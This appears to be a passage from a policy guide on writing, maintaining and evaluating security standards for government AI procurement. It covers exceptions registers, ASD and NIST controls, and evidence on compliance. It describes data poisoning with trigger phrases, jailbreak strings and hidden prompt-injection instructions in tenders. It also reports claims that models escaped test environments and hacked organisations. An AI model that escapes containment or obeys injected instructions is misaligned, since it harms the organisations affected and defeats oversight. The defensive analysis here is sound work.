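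As Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* explains, the department then has to write it into two existing instruments: DFARS, its procurement regulation, and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its scheme for assessing whether contractors protect sensitive information. The requirements would apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department.

A companion section requires a policy for AI that the department itself uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists data poisoning, counterfeit parts, unauthorised access and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) among the risks the policy must address. The policy was due 180 days after enactment, in mid-June 2026, and a report was due by 31 August, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*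 (2025).

Neither the policy nor the framework appears to be public as of early December 2026. CMMC's second phase, which would have required outside certification, was due on 10 November, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026). Wakeman (2026) reports in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* that the department suspended that phase on 13 July and began a 60-day review, keeping only self-assessments. Officials were still working through contractors' feedback in September, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. If the AI framework joined CMMC today, contractors would assess their own compliance with it.

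The Pentagon sent its buyers guidance on AI in October, but Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes it as support for presidential directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Contractors can prepare for the security framework by following NIST's work on AI. In *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring says it expects the Pentagon to consider that work, because the department has often required compliance with NIST standards.

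Congress avoided inventing a new scheme by relying on an existing one, but this also tied the AI requirements to that scheme's problems. A drafter in the same position can also write the evidence requirements into each contract, so that the buyer can ask for a test report even if the certification scheme stops.

### What a sound exception contains

Some suppliers will be unable or unwilling to meet a control, and the buyer may still have good reason to want their product. The GSA clause allows for this in one case, when a contractor's product lacks a required capability at the time the government awards the contract. The contractor can then provide an interim means, in effect a compensating control, while it works on adding the capability.

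An exception should state five things:

1. *The reason.* It should say why the supplier can't meet this control for this system. "Not feasible" isn't enough.
2. *The compensating control.* It must reduce the same risk as the control it replaces. A certificate for a secure data centre is worth having, but it doesn't make up for unknown training data.
3. *The risk owner.* This is the official whose service would suffer, and who can refuse the exception.
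4. *The expiry date.* The exception ends on that date unless the owner approves it again on fresh evidence.
5. *The register entry.* One list for the whole organisation shows who has which exceptions and why.

Somebody should test the compensating control before the owner signs the exception. If that control is only planned, the system has neither the required control nor its substitute until the substitute is in place.

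### A supplier that won't disclose its training data

Suppose the housing department's standard includes this control: *The supplier must give the department a full list of the sources used to train the model.* The supplier rents its model from a large developer, which says the list is a trade secret and won't give it to anyone.

The refusal is common enough that GSA allowed for it. Its June draft let contractors omit trade secrets from their required documentation, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

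The department first has to work out what the list was for. Like the UK code's rule on documenting public data, it was meant to let someone check whether the model had learned from a poisoned source. The developer can check this without handing over the list. But the developer might be wrong, or nobody might ever discover the poisoning, so the department also needs safeguards that work even if the model is already poisoned.

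Its register entry could read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Control | Supplier must list all sources of training data |
| Reason | The developer treats the list as a trade secret and has refused both the supplier and the department in writing |
| Risk | A poisoned source could make the chatbot give false answers when a tenant uses a certain phrase |
| Compensating control: tracing | When the department reports a suspect source, the developer checks its records and replies within five working days |
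| Compensating control: access | The chatbot's account can read only the next payment's date and amount, for the tenant who has logged in, and can change nothing |
| Compensating control: display | Ordinary software copies the date and amount from the database to the screen, so the model can't alter them |
| Remaining risk | Wrong general advice, such as telling a tenant who qualifies for housing benefit not to apply |
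| Risk owner | Director of housing benefit |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or sooner if the supplier changes the model or the chatbot gets a new tool |

The limits on access and display provide most of the protection, because they don't depend on the developer's honesty. The department can test both in an afternoon. It can also test the tracing promise by asking about a harmless website and checking whether a useful answer arrives within five days.

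The director might accept the risk of wrong advice if every answer about eligibility links to the official rules and the helpline, and if staff check a sample of answers each week. If the chatbot could approve claims, the director should refuse the exception, because a poisoned model could do serious harm within its normal permissions and none of the compensating controls would stop it.

### When the control is at fault

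The register also helps the people who wrote the standard. If only one supplier out of 12 asks for an exception to a control, the supplier probably has a problem, but if nine ask and all offer the same alternative, the control is probably badly written.

In the training data example, the drafter required a list of training sources, but the department only needed to know whether particular sources were on it. A better control would be: *The developer must keep a record of its training sources and, within five working days of a request, tell the department whether a named source is among them.* Most of the nine suppliers could meet this control without an exception, and the department would learn more from their answers than from a list it had no time to read.

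A control can be sound even when it has many exceptions. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that the Pentagon suspended the next phase of CMMC partly because companies were struggling to meet existing standards. The rules may have been unreasonable, or the companies may have neglected their security for years.

The reasons in the register can help tell these cases apart. "No developer will release this" and "our product does the same thing another way" point to a fault in the control's wording. "We need another six months" and "this would cost too much" point to a supplier that is behind and may need exactly this control. The drafter should also look for suppliers that comply, because if two small companies meet a control, it is possible even if a large one says it isn't.

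An exceptions register works only if offices record their exceptions honestly. Some offices will ignore a control rather than fill in a form, so an empty register may only mean that nobody uses it. Assessors can compare the register with the control failures they find.

### The case against lenient exceptions

A chatbot with an approved exception to a control is as easy to attack as one whose owner ignored the control, and the signed approval can make managers feel safer than they are.

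Leniency is also unfair to suppliers that comply. Suppose one bidder spends £80,000 to separate customers' data and another asks for an exception. If the department grants it, the second bidder can offer a lower price and win. Other suppliers will notice, and fewer will spend the money next time. The department should decide which controls allow exceptions before bidding opens, and offer the same terms to every bidder.

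Exceptions can undermine each other. The department might excuse a supplier from encrypting some records because staff review the access logs every day. A year later, another team might excuse the same supplier from keeping detailed logs. Each decision looked reasonable by itself, but the records now have neither protection. Whoever approves an exception should first search the register for existing exceptions that rely on the control being waived.

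Temporary exceptions tend to become permanent. By the time one expires, the service may have thousands of users, the official who approved the exception may have moved on, and renewing it is quick. One remedy is to make renewal harder each time. For example, the director could approve the first year, but a second year would require approval from the department's top official and a written explanation of why the supplier still doesn't comply.

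A department that refuses every exception may lose the best product over a minor control, or its staff may turn to unapproved tools, as most respondents to the Irish survey feared. It should instead be strict about a few controls and flexible about the rest. For AI systems, the strict list should include the limits on what a manipulated or poisoned model can reach, because most compensating controls depend on those limits. A drafter can write "no exceptions" beside each control on that list.

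## Keeping the standard current

An outdated control does the most harm when it allows no exceptions, because organisations must keep following it. NIST left its old password rules in place for 14 years, and controls for AI will probably go out of date faster because suppliers replace models within months and attackers change their methods whenever the old ones stop working. Before publishing the first edition of an AI standard, an agency should decide who will revise it, how often, and how long organisations will have to adopt each revision.

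### The parts of a maintenance process

A maintenance process has six parts:

1. *An owner.* A named post, with staff and a budget, decides what changes. A working group that disbands on publication day can't do this.
2. *A fixed cycle.* Published dates let organisations plan their own work. They also make the owner look at controls that nobody has complained about.
3. *Triggers.* Certain events start a revision without waiting for the next date.
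4. *A change log.* For each change, the owner gives the control's number, the old and new wording, the reason, and what an organisation that already complies now has to do differently.
5. *Rules for retiring controls.* The owner never gives an old number to a new control, and keeps withdrawn text available because old contracts and test reports refer to it.
6. *A transition period.* Organisations get some time between publication and the day assessors start applying the new text.

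The Australian Signals Directorate's *Using the cyber security framework* (2026) lists five events that may call for fresh work on a system's risks: a change in security policy, a new threat, a control that works less well than planned, a major incident and a major change to the system's architecture. All five can also be used to trigger a review of a standard. An incident should count if it happened to any organisation that had met the standard, because the standard's controls evidently weren't enough.

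For AI, the list should also include repeated exceptions to the same control, which may mean the drafter wrote that control badly, and a new edition of any document the standard cites.

Each event that triggers a review needs a deadline and a person responsible for the decision. For example, the standard could require the head of standards to decide within ten working days of a breach whether a control must change. Without a deadline, every event is likely to wait for the next annual review.

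### Australia's quarterly manual

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) revises its Information Security Manual every three months. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *New Information Security Manual format now available* (2022) gives this as the official schedule, and ASD has kept to it in 2025 and 2026, with releases in March, June, September and December. Updates used to be more frequent. GovTech Review's *ACSC updates Information Security Manual* (2019) reports the ninth update in nine months.

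The releases can be large. The Australian Signals Directorate's *September 2026 changes* (2026) lists 44 new controls, seven of them on AI agents. Under these seven, each agent should have its own identity, separate from those of staff and other agents. The organisation should keep a register of its agents, listing each one's owner, purpose, credentials, tools and data. It should give agents only the tools they need, and log everything the agents do with those tools.

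One of the seven, Australia's ISM-2157, limits an agent to what its current task requires, and never allows it to do more than the person using it could do. NIST's least-privilege control doesn't specify whether an agent's access should match only its current task or everything anyone might ask of it.

ISM-2158 is less successful. It sensibly recommends treating any text that an agent retrieves from outside as untrusted. But it also recommends preventing that text from overriding the system's instructions, which nobody can guarantee with a language model. The same control covers access rules, tool permissions and human approval, which ordinary software can protect. ASD could have put those three in a separate control that an assessor could test and an organisation could pass.

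ASD also changed "users" to "human users" in 37 older controls, presumably because agents now have accounts too. Anyone adding agents to an existing standard will need to check each mention of "users" in the same way, because some rules, such as completing annual training, make sense only for people, while others, such as ending access when it is no longer needed, should also cover agents.

### Two AI controls and their revisions

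ASD's first two AI controls appeared in the Australian Signals Directorate's *June 2024 Changes* (2024). One of them, ISM-1924, recommended that applications built on language models check the perplexity of users' prompts. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the *N* pieces of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

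If a language model gives each piece of a text a one-in-20 chance of coming next, for example, the text's perplexity is 20. Ordinary sentences have low perplexity. Attackers sometimes add strings of near-gibberish to a prompt to get past a model's restrictions, and these tend to have high perplexity, so a filter can catch many of them.

Fifteen months later, the Australian Signals Directorate's *September 2025 changes* (2025) widened the control from language models to generative AI in general, and from harmful content to any unintended behaviour. ASD announced no change to the method, but measuring perplexity can't achieve the wider aim. The hidden instruction in the construction company's tender was ordinary English, so its perplexity would have been low, and it reached the model in a document rather than in a user's prompt. The filter may still be worth having, but ASD had tied the control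 to one trick that attackers use, and broadening the wording didn't help much.

ISM-2113 has a shorter history. It must date from June, because the new controls in the Australian Signals Directorate's *March 2026 changes* (2026) stop at number 2103 and ASD amended 2113 in September. At first it recommended that AI applications flag risky actions for human approval, with each organisation deciding which actions were risky. Since September it has recommended that applications require human approval for "sensitive or high-impact actions".

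The new version is stronger, because under the old one an agency could have decided that only payments above $1 million were risky. But ASD has replaced a blank with a phrase that people will interpret differently. A licensing office may think that changing a boat's registered address is routine, while an assessor may think it is sensitive because renewal notices go there. A few examples would have prevented most of these disagreements.

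Such a quick change also makes extra work for agencies. An agency that read the June release, chose its list of risky actions in July and had the supplier build the approval screen in August had to reopen the work in September.

### Retiring and renumbering controls

ASD withdraws far fewer controls than it adds. In September 2026 it added 44, rescinded one on switching off an unused network protocol, and merged another into a similar control. Sometimes it narrows a control instead of withdrawing it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *December 2025 changes* (2025) removes fax machines from a control on office printers and adds a control on having a policy for general-purpose AI. ASD also sometimes reinstates a control it had withdrawn. The Australian Signals Directorate's *June 2025 changes* (2025) brings back an older control on analysing security risks and makes system owners responsible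 for it.

In its change notes, ASD clearly describes what it changed but seldom explains why. An agency that has spent money on disabling a network protocol can't tell whether ASD dropped that advice because the danger has passed, because another control now covers it, or because the advice was never much use. A one-sentence explanation with each change would be enough to tell them.

ASD has also reused a label for a different principle. In September 2025, it renamed principle RES-05, on resuming business after an incident, as REC-01. In March 2026, it gave the label RES-05 to a new principle on coordinating the response to incidents. Two assessors' reports written a year apart could therefore both cite RES-05 but refer to different principles. The numbers of individual controls are less likely to cause this confusion. When ASD split a control on testing software in March, one half kept the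 old number and the other got a new one.

Before an owner retires a control, somebody should search the exceptions register for offices that rely on it as a compensating control. Those offices will need another safeguard first.

### NIST's editions and releases

NIST doesn't revise its taxonomy of attacks on a fixed cycle. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) came out as a first draft in October 2019 and was still a draft 41 months later, when Oprea and Vassilev replaced it with another. NIST marked the old draft as obsolete the same day and named its successor, so that nobody who found the old one through a search engine would rely on it by mistake. NIST approved the next edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, on 20 March 2025. The draft of the 2026 edition followed on 9 November.

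Each edition since 2023 has its year in its number, so anyone citing it can say exactly which list of attacks they used.

SP 800-53 changes more slowly. The fourth full revision came out in 2013 and the fifth in 2020. Between full revisions, NIST can issue smaller releases, such as release 5.2.0 in 2025. NIST links every control in its overlay outline to that release, so reviewers can see the text the drafters were adapting. If a contract cites only "SP 800-53 Revision 5", the parties could disagree about which release applies.

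| Document | How its owner revises it | Time between recent versions |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's Information Security Manual | Quarterly releases | 3 months |
| NIST's attack taxonomy | Dated editions, at no fixed interval | About 20 months from the 2025 edition to the 2026 draft |
| SP 800-53 | Full revisions, with numbered releases in between | 7 years between the last two full revisions |

These differences are partly sensible. Thousands of organisations have built their assessments, software and contracts around SP 800-53, so every change to it is expensive, and most of its controls don't depend on the latest attacks. A list of attacks, by contrast, has to keep up with new ones, and 20 months is a long time in a field where agents have gone from a curiosity to a product that government departments buy.

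### The overlay that didn't arrive

In its January 2026 outline, NIST planned to issue two drafts from its work on AI overlays for public comment by the end of June 2026, the close of the third quarter of the US government's fiscal year. One would explain the method behind all the overlays, and the other would be the overlay for predictive AI.

On 2 December, five months later, NIST's project page still listed the January outline as the latest text. The only news since then was the October name change. The page gives no reason for the delay and no new date. NIST had planned to finish the whole series in 2027 "pending available resources", so it may be short of staff or money, but it hasn't given this as the cause.

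A project owner who misses a date should post a new one on the project page, or say that there isn't one. Missing a date is forgivable, particularly for a method that nobody has tried before, but leaving the old date in place is harder to excuse. An agency that told its suppliers in February to expect a draft overlay by the summer has had nothing to show them, and can't tell whether to wait another month or write its own controls.

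Anyone who depends on another body's timetable can set a fallback date. The agency could have decided in February to issue interim controls based on the outline if no draft appeared by the end of July, and to withdraw them when the overlay came out.

### When a cited document changes

A standard can go out of date when a document it cites is revised. In NIST's overlay outline, every control has a field for the relevant attack identifiers, and the field's name includes the edition they come from, "NIST AI 100-2e2025". The new draft taxonomy is in a different series, as SP 2400-102, so NIST will have to change at least the field's name if it adopts the new edition.

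The identifiers are the greater worry. NIST's announcement of the draft includes an index of attacks and a new index for attacks on agents, but NIST doesn't say whether existing attacks keep their numbers. If they do, updating the overlay takes an afternoon. If some numbers have changed, a control that used to cite model extraction might now cite something else, and a reader of the overlay wouldn't notice. Anyone who has used the identifiers in their own standard should compare the two editions line by line. The comment period is open until 18 December 2026, which leaves time to ask NIST for a table that matches old numbers to new ones.

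The order in which NIST plans to publish its overlays could add to the confusion. The volume on agents comes last, so it will probably cite the new index, while the volume on predictive AI may still cite the 2025 edition. An organisation using both volumes would then need to consult two lists of attacks.

A drafter can avoid outdated references by not naming an edition, as ASD did in the other AI control of June 2024. That control recommended that developers address the ten risks in OWASP's Top 10 for language model applications, and ASD's change note doesn't mention an edition. The control therefore stays current when OWASP revises its list. However, OWASP can also change what Australian agencies have to do without consulting ASD, and a revision might put a compliant supplier out of compliance overnight.

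It is usually better to name the edition and assign someone to check every quarter for a new one. That person decides whether to adopt it, and the change gets an entry in the log like any other.

### Quick guidance around a slow core

A public body can keep its main standard stable and publish guidance beside it that changes more often. For example, the standard can require that an agent have no more access than it needs, and the guidance can describe how attackers are currently abusing agents' access. Organisations then know which text is stable enough to build on.

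*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is non-binding guidance written by six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published it on 1 May 2026. The agencies acknowledge that the relevant standards are immature, but advise organisations to manage AI within their existing security frameworks rather than as a separate subject. An appendix sets out the ordinary security measures to consider before adopting any agents.

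The guide describes an organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only when it installs the agent. Other agents come to rely on it. An attacker then gets in through a minor tool that the agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the agent had permission to take these actions.

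Four months later, ASD's manual had controls against much of this, including those on unique identities, registers of agents and access limited to the task. Unlike the guide, the manual binds Australian government bodies. The two layers ought to work together this way, with advice published first and the parts that prove useful and testable then moving into the standard.

The US government followed a similar course in October. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. It also uses the new federal term for AI. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the document came after a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models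 had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations.

The three agencies made the document easy to replace. They numbered it version 1.0 and expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details. They also tied it to older texts; for instance, the practice of limiting an agent's access carries the reference PR.AA-05, an entry in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. An organisation that already uses that framework can see where the new advice belongs, and the reference will still work if version 2.0 rewrites the practice.

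Its scope is narrower than its title suggests. The practices deal with "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. NIST, NSA and CISA count an agent that obeys a prompt injection as instructed, so a department whose assistant follows a hidden order in a tender will need other guidance. "Control" here means keeping command of the agent, and has little to do with the security controls in SP 800-53.

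The core is due for an update here as well. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May, with more than 400 participants. Its November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists future work that includes updating SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to handling security incidents. The October practices rely heavily on the current revision, so somebody will have to check their references to the guide too when NIST updates it.

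### Problems with layers

Public bodies can issue guidance quickly partly because they skip steps. ASD issued advice on the most advanced AI models on 9 April 2026 and updated it on 30 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyber Security Centre published updated guidance on frontier models' impact* (2026). Three weeks is too short for a public consultation, a formal response and a trial. Skipping these steps is acceptable for advice that organisations can ignore, but it would be a poor way to make rules, so a standard's owner should consult before turning guidance into a requirement.

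The guidance also accumulates across several documents. An Australian department planning to use an AI agent might read the government's protective security policy, the quarterly manual, the six-agency guide and the April advice. The policy gained requirements on AI training this year, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Release 2026 now available* (2026). Home Affairs has also issued an advisory, described in iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, that mostly tells agencies to go back and apply the manual. That is good advice, but a small agency may have to read several other documents before reaching it.

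The layers can also contradict each other. The Australian Signals Directorate states that its advice on particular operating systems, applications and devices "may take precedence" over the manual. The word "may" lets an assessor decide either way. Under a firmer rule, a later, more specific notice would apply until its expiry date, and the standard would apply in every other case.

### How long a new threat goes uncovered

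Suppose someone discovers a new attack on AI agents that none of a standard's controls address. An organisation that does only what the standard requires will stay exposed until the next revision begins, the standard's owner drafts and publishes a control, and the transition period ends.

If an attack is equally likely to turn up at any point in the cycle, the average wait for the next revision is half the interval between revisions. So

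average delay = *R*/2 + *D* + *T*

where *R* is the interval, *D* the time for drafting and consultation, and *T* the transition period. The figures below are illustrative, and don't describe any real standard.

| | Annual cycle | Quarterly cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a revision to begin | 6 months | 1.5 months |
| Drafting and consultation | 9 months | 3 months |
| Transition period | 12 months | 3 months |
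| Average delay | 27 months | 7.5 months |

An attack discovered just after a revision begins isn't covered until the next revision, so the longest delays are 33 months and nine months.

Revising the standard more often accounts for the smallest part of the difference. Of the 19.5 months saved, nine come from the shorter transition, six from faster drafting and 4.5 from the shorter interval between revisions. An agency that switched to quarterly revisions and changed nothing else would still average 22.5 months, while one that kept its annual cycle but cut drafting and transition to three months each would average 12.

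The formula makes both cycles look faster than they are, because it assumes that the owner hears about the attack at once and finishes drafting on time. NIST announced its overlays in August 2025. Even if it published the final versions in January 2027, the earliest month in its plan, drafting would have taken more than 16 months.

Many organisations will also act before the standard requires them to. A bank that reads about a new attack on Monday may have blocked it by Friday. The delay matters most for organisations that do only what the standard requires, which often have the fewest people working on security.

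Drafters can set a shorter transition for some systems than for others. A new system can meet a new control from its first day, since nobody has to rebuild it. The owner of an existing system can have six months to comply if they take a simple precaution in the meantime, such as switching off the tool that the attack exploits. If the precaution makes the system unusable, the owner has good reason to comply sooner.

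### The cost of frequent change

Every revision makes work for the people who must comply, even when their systems haven't changed. The security consultancy Cybernion (2026) says that in June 2026 ASD added four controls that explicitly cover AI, and that assessors will now test systems holding sensitive data against those controls. Cybernion sells help with such assessments, so it has a reason to stress the urgency, but it is right that old evidence won't cover a new control.

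As a rough estimate of the burden, suppose an agency has 20 systems, and it takes half an hour to decide whether a new control applies to a system and whether the system meets it. Checking all 20 systems against the 44 controls in the September release would take 440 hours, or nearly 12 weeks for one person. That is most of the 13-week quarter before the next release, and it doesn't include time to fix any gaps.

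The real figure should be lower. A sensible agency would rule out many of the controls once for all its systems, such as the five on a type of network encryption it may not use. Most releases are also smaller. Going by ASD's numbering, the March release added about nine controls. But the control numbers rose from 1924 in June 2024 to 2167 in September 2026, which suggests that agencies have had about 240 new controls to consider in 27 months. An agency on the slow cycle in the table would only now be applying its response to an attack discovered when ASD wrote its first AI controls.

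People who spend all their time checking paperwork have no time for security work. Changing controls too often may also encourage them to delay implementation, which is a bad incentive for a standard's owner to create, because the next release could alter whatever they have just finished. The agency that built its approval screen in August, for example, would have done better to wait.

Supplier contracts usually refer to a standard as it stood on a certain date. If a contract instead requires compliance with "the current version", the supplier is agreeing to meet requirements that nobody has written yet, and will charge for the risk. One compromise is to require the version in force at the last annual assessment, plus any urgent notices that the buyer passes on.

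An owner can reduce the work in several ways without slowing down the changes that matter:

- *Separate real changes from edits.* ASD lists at the end of its notes the controls it has reworded without changing their intent, so readers can skip them.
- *Publish a version that software can read.* ASD has done this since September 2022, in a format that NIST developed. An agency's software can then compare two releases and show which of its systems each change affects.
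- *Label each change by urgency.* A control that stops an attack already in use might apply within a month, and everything else at the next annual assessment.
- *Review old controls as well as new threats.* If the owner examines a quarter of the list at each quarterly release, every control gets a yearly check, and those that no longer do any good can go.

Keeping changeable details out of the standard also helps. The continual monitoring and updating that the NIST proof supports can then happen daily without changes to the rules. For example, a standard can require testers to test each new version of a chatbot against current attacks, and they can add new attacks to their private collection without changing that requirement.

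### A schedule for a small ministry

The Ministry of Fisheries has one official who spends two days a week on its AI rules, so it can't copy ASD. It doesn't need to, because it has only three AI systems. It could divide its rules into three layers and revise each at its own pace. The delays in the table come from the same formula and are also illustrative.

| Layer | Example | Revision | Drafting | Transition | Average delay |
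|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core rules | A person approves every change to a licence | Once a year | 4 months | 6 months | 16 months |
| List of attacks that every risk assessment must cover | Hidden instructions in boat surveys | Every quarter | 1 month | 1 month | 3.5 months |
| Urgent notices | Stop the agent from opening attachments | When needed | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |

The core rules can wait 16 months because they limit what the agent can do, whatever trick an attacker uses. The official can update the list of attacks without doing original research. Each quarter, they can read what ASD, the NCSC and NIST have published, add anything that could affect the ministry's three systems, and record its source in the log.

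An urgent notice should expire after six months unless the official proposes it as a core rule, with consultation, before then. Without this limit, the ministry will accumulate old notices, and a new administrator will find that the agent is still forbidden, for reasons nobody remembers, to open attachments years after the supplier fixed the fault.

The schedule's weak point is that it depends on the official, who might leave or be moved to other work. The top official's internal policy should therefore name a deputy and set out what happens if a yearly revision is missed. For example, it could bar the ministry from giving its agents new tools until the revision is done. The licensing office, which always wants new tools, would then have a reason to ask about the delay.

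## Finding out whether the standard improves security

The Ministry of Fisheries could revise its rules on time every year and still not know whether they make its licence records safer. To find out, it has to ask whether people follow the rules, whether following them reduces incidents, and whether the improvement is worth the cost. Each question needs its own data, because every office might follow a rule that stops no attacks.

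| Question | Data that can answer it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Do organisations follow the standard? | Independent checks on a random sample of systems | Organisations' reports about themselves |
| Does following it reduce incidents? | Results from similar organisations with and without the standard | Careful organisations adopt standards sooner and have fewer incidents anyway |
| Is it worth the cost? | Staff hours, fees and delays, set against the losses avoided | Leaving out the time people spend preparing for inspections |

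### Flaws that remain under full compliance

In September 2013, auditors certified that the American retailer Target met the payment card industry's security standard. Two months later, Target suffered a large data breach. To find weaknesses in security standards, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance Cautions*, assumed that an organisation did everything a standard required and nothing else, then asked what could still go wrong.

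Six researchers, with an average of 14 years' experience in digital security, divided up three American standards and read them line by line. All six read the tax standard independently and discarded any problem they couldn't agree on. Four outside experts who worked with the standards then judged a selection of the problems.

| Standard | Controls | Problems found | Experts' verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
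| Federal tax information (IRS Publication 1075) | 309 | 81 | 17 confirmed, 1 plausible, 2 rejected |
| Payment cards (PCI DSS) | 851 | 46 | 18 confirmed, 2 plausible |
| Electricity grid (NERC CIP 007-6) | 79 | 21 | 1 confirmed, 7 plausible, 1 rejected |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 36 confirmed, 10 plausible, 3 rejected |

Stevens and colleagues deliberately gave the experts most of the serious problems, so we can't conclude that three-quarters of all 148 are real. The expert on the electricity standard, who had helped write that series of standards, confirmed only one problem in nine. He said other documents in the series covered some of the gaps. The researchers didn't measure how often attackers exploited any of these weaknesses.

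Even so, some of the mistakes would be easy to repeat in an AI standard. The tax standard required a review after any "significant change" without defining the term, and the same phrase appears in the UK's Secure by Design policy. Nearly half of its problems, including the rule that passwords must expire, were in a section the tax authority had copied from an old version of SP 800-53.

The card standard also required extra audit checks only if a company had certain optional safeguards, such as automated monitoring, so a company could avoid the checks by not having the safeguards. A drafter would make the same mistake by writing "if the assistant has an output filter, the department must test it monthly". The drafter should either require the filter or leave it out of the standard.

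Stevens and colleagues had trouble reporting their findings. They contacted the tax authority nine times in three months and received only automated replies. The card industry's standards council had already made one of their recommended changes in the next version of its standard, and was considering their comments on ambiguous wording. The electricity expert promised to raise their findings in future working groups, but the next revision was years away. Staff at NIST offered to use the findings in later documents. The organisations that catalogue software flaws said that flaws in standards were outside their remit.

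An agency can avoid this by printing on the standard's first page an address for reporting flaws, and promising a reply within, say, 20 working days. Before publication, it can also have a few people who didn't write the draft repeat the researchers' exercise.

### What independent checks found in the UK

Most organisations don't follow standards perfectly, and their own reports are a poor guide to how far they fall short. From 2018, British departments scored themselves each year against minimum security measures, and nobody independent checked the scores. Officials used them to estimate that 25% of government organisations met the minimum in 2022.

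GovAssure, the scheme for checking critical government systems, replaced this method in April 2023. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) gives the first year's results. Thirty-five organisations assessed 72 of their critical systems, and independent assessors reviewed 58 of them. Departments had largely overestimated how well they could withstand an attack, particularly those with the weakest security. Several basic controls were weak across departments, including tracking equipment and software, monitoring for attacks and planning how to respond. Officials told ministers in April 2024 that the risk was extremely high.

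The new results can't be compared directly with the 25%, because GovAssure uses a different standard and assesses systems rather than whole organisations. They also don't show how secure government systems are on average, because departments chose which systems to put forward. Officials left out ageing "legacy" systems, of which departments had at least 228. The National Audit Office thinks these are probably less secure than the systems assessed.

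Self-assessment will be most misleading in the offices that most need help if the weakest AI teams overestimate themselves the most. An agency that can't afford to check every system can check a random tenth, compare the results with those teams' own scores, and use the difference to correct the remaining self-assessments.

The auditors also found that officials had no comprehensive way to measure whether their security programmes were working. The UK government replied in January 2026 with its *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026). In it, the government conceded that it would not achieve its earlier aim of making all public bodies resilient to known methods of attack by 2030. It also set up a Government Cyber Unit, with over £210 million of central investment, to direct departments more firmly.

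The plan includes a target that, from April 2029, two-thirds of the systems GovAssure assesses should meet at least 75% of their required outcomes. This measures compliance, and departments could reach it by submitting systems that meet the outcomes more easily. A system could also meet 75% of its outcomes and still be breached because of one it missed.

The government's plan to have a single record of incidents across government by April 2029 is more promising. If officials also note which outcomes each affected system had met, they can start to find out which controls prevent incidents.

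### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

The best evidence that a short, prescriptive standard helps comes from Cyber Essentials, a British certification scheme launched in 2014. Its five groups of controls cover firewalls, secure settings, user access, malicious software and security updates. Organisations complete a self-assessment, which a certification body verifies. They can also pay for independent testing to earn a higher certificate.

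Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) brings together three kinds of evidence, the first of which is technical. In 2015, Jose Such and colleagues examined 200 weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet, and found that the scheme's controls dealt with 99% of them. In 2019, they found 137 weaknesses across 20 small and medium-sized firms. The controls fully dealt with 69% and partly dealt with another 29%. These results show that the controls can block common attacks, but they don't measure how well ordinary firms maintain the controls.

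Insurance data comes closer to measuring harm. Certified organisations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* gives a newer figure from a speech by the cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, who said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to claim. Neither percentage by itself shows that certification caused the difference, although Clark said "we can now prove" the scheme's effectiveness.

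Pye Tait Consulting also surveyed 606 organisations that had held a certificate and 516 that never had. In the first group, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats. However, organisations without a certificate were about as confident in their own security as those with one, so confidence is a poor measure of whether a standard works. The researchers decided against counting successful attacks because attacks may be rare and victims may not report them.

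The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations had a certificate under the scheme in February 2024, and that cyberattacks in the UK were at record highs. This isn't evidence that the controls fail, because a scheme with so few members can protect them well and barely change the national total of attacks.

### Careful organisations are likelier to join

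The insurance figures may partly reflect selection bias, because firms that apply for a security certificate probably took security more seriously than other firms even before they applied.

Suppose certification has no effect on security, and each year 1% of careful firms and 10% of careless firms make an insurance claim. If 90% of certified firms are careful, their overall claim rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%. If only 10% of uncertified firms are careful, their rate is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10%, or 9.1%. Certified firms then have a claim rate 79% lower, solely because more of them are careful.

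Those assumptions are extreme. If 70% of certified firms and 30% of uncertified ones are careful, and careless firms are only three times as likely to claim as careful ones, selection alone would make certified firms about 33% less likely to claim. Together with the technical evidence, this suggests that Cyber Essentials prevents some incidents, but probably fewer than the headline figures imply.

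Pye Tait asked the scheme's users how fully they would have put each group of controls in place without it, and the average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. Taken literally, these answers mean that certification changed very little, though people may overestimate what they would have done unprompted. One large business said it had noticed 500 or 600 machines at the end of their working life only because of the scheme.

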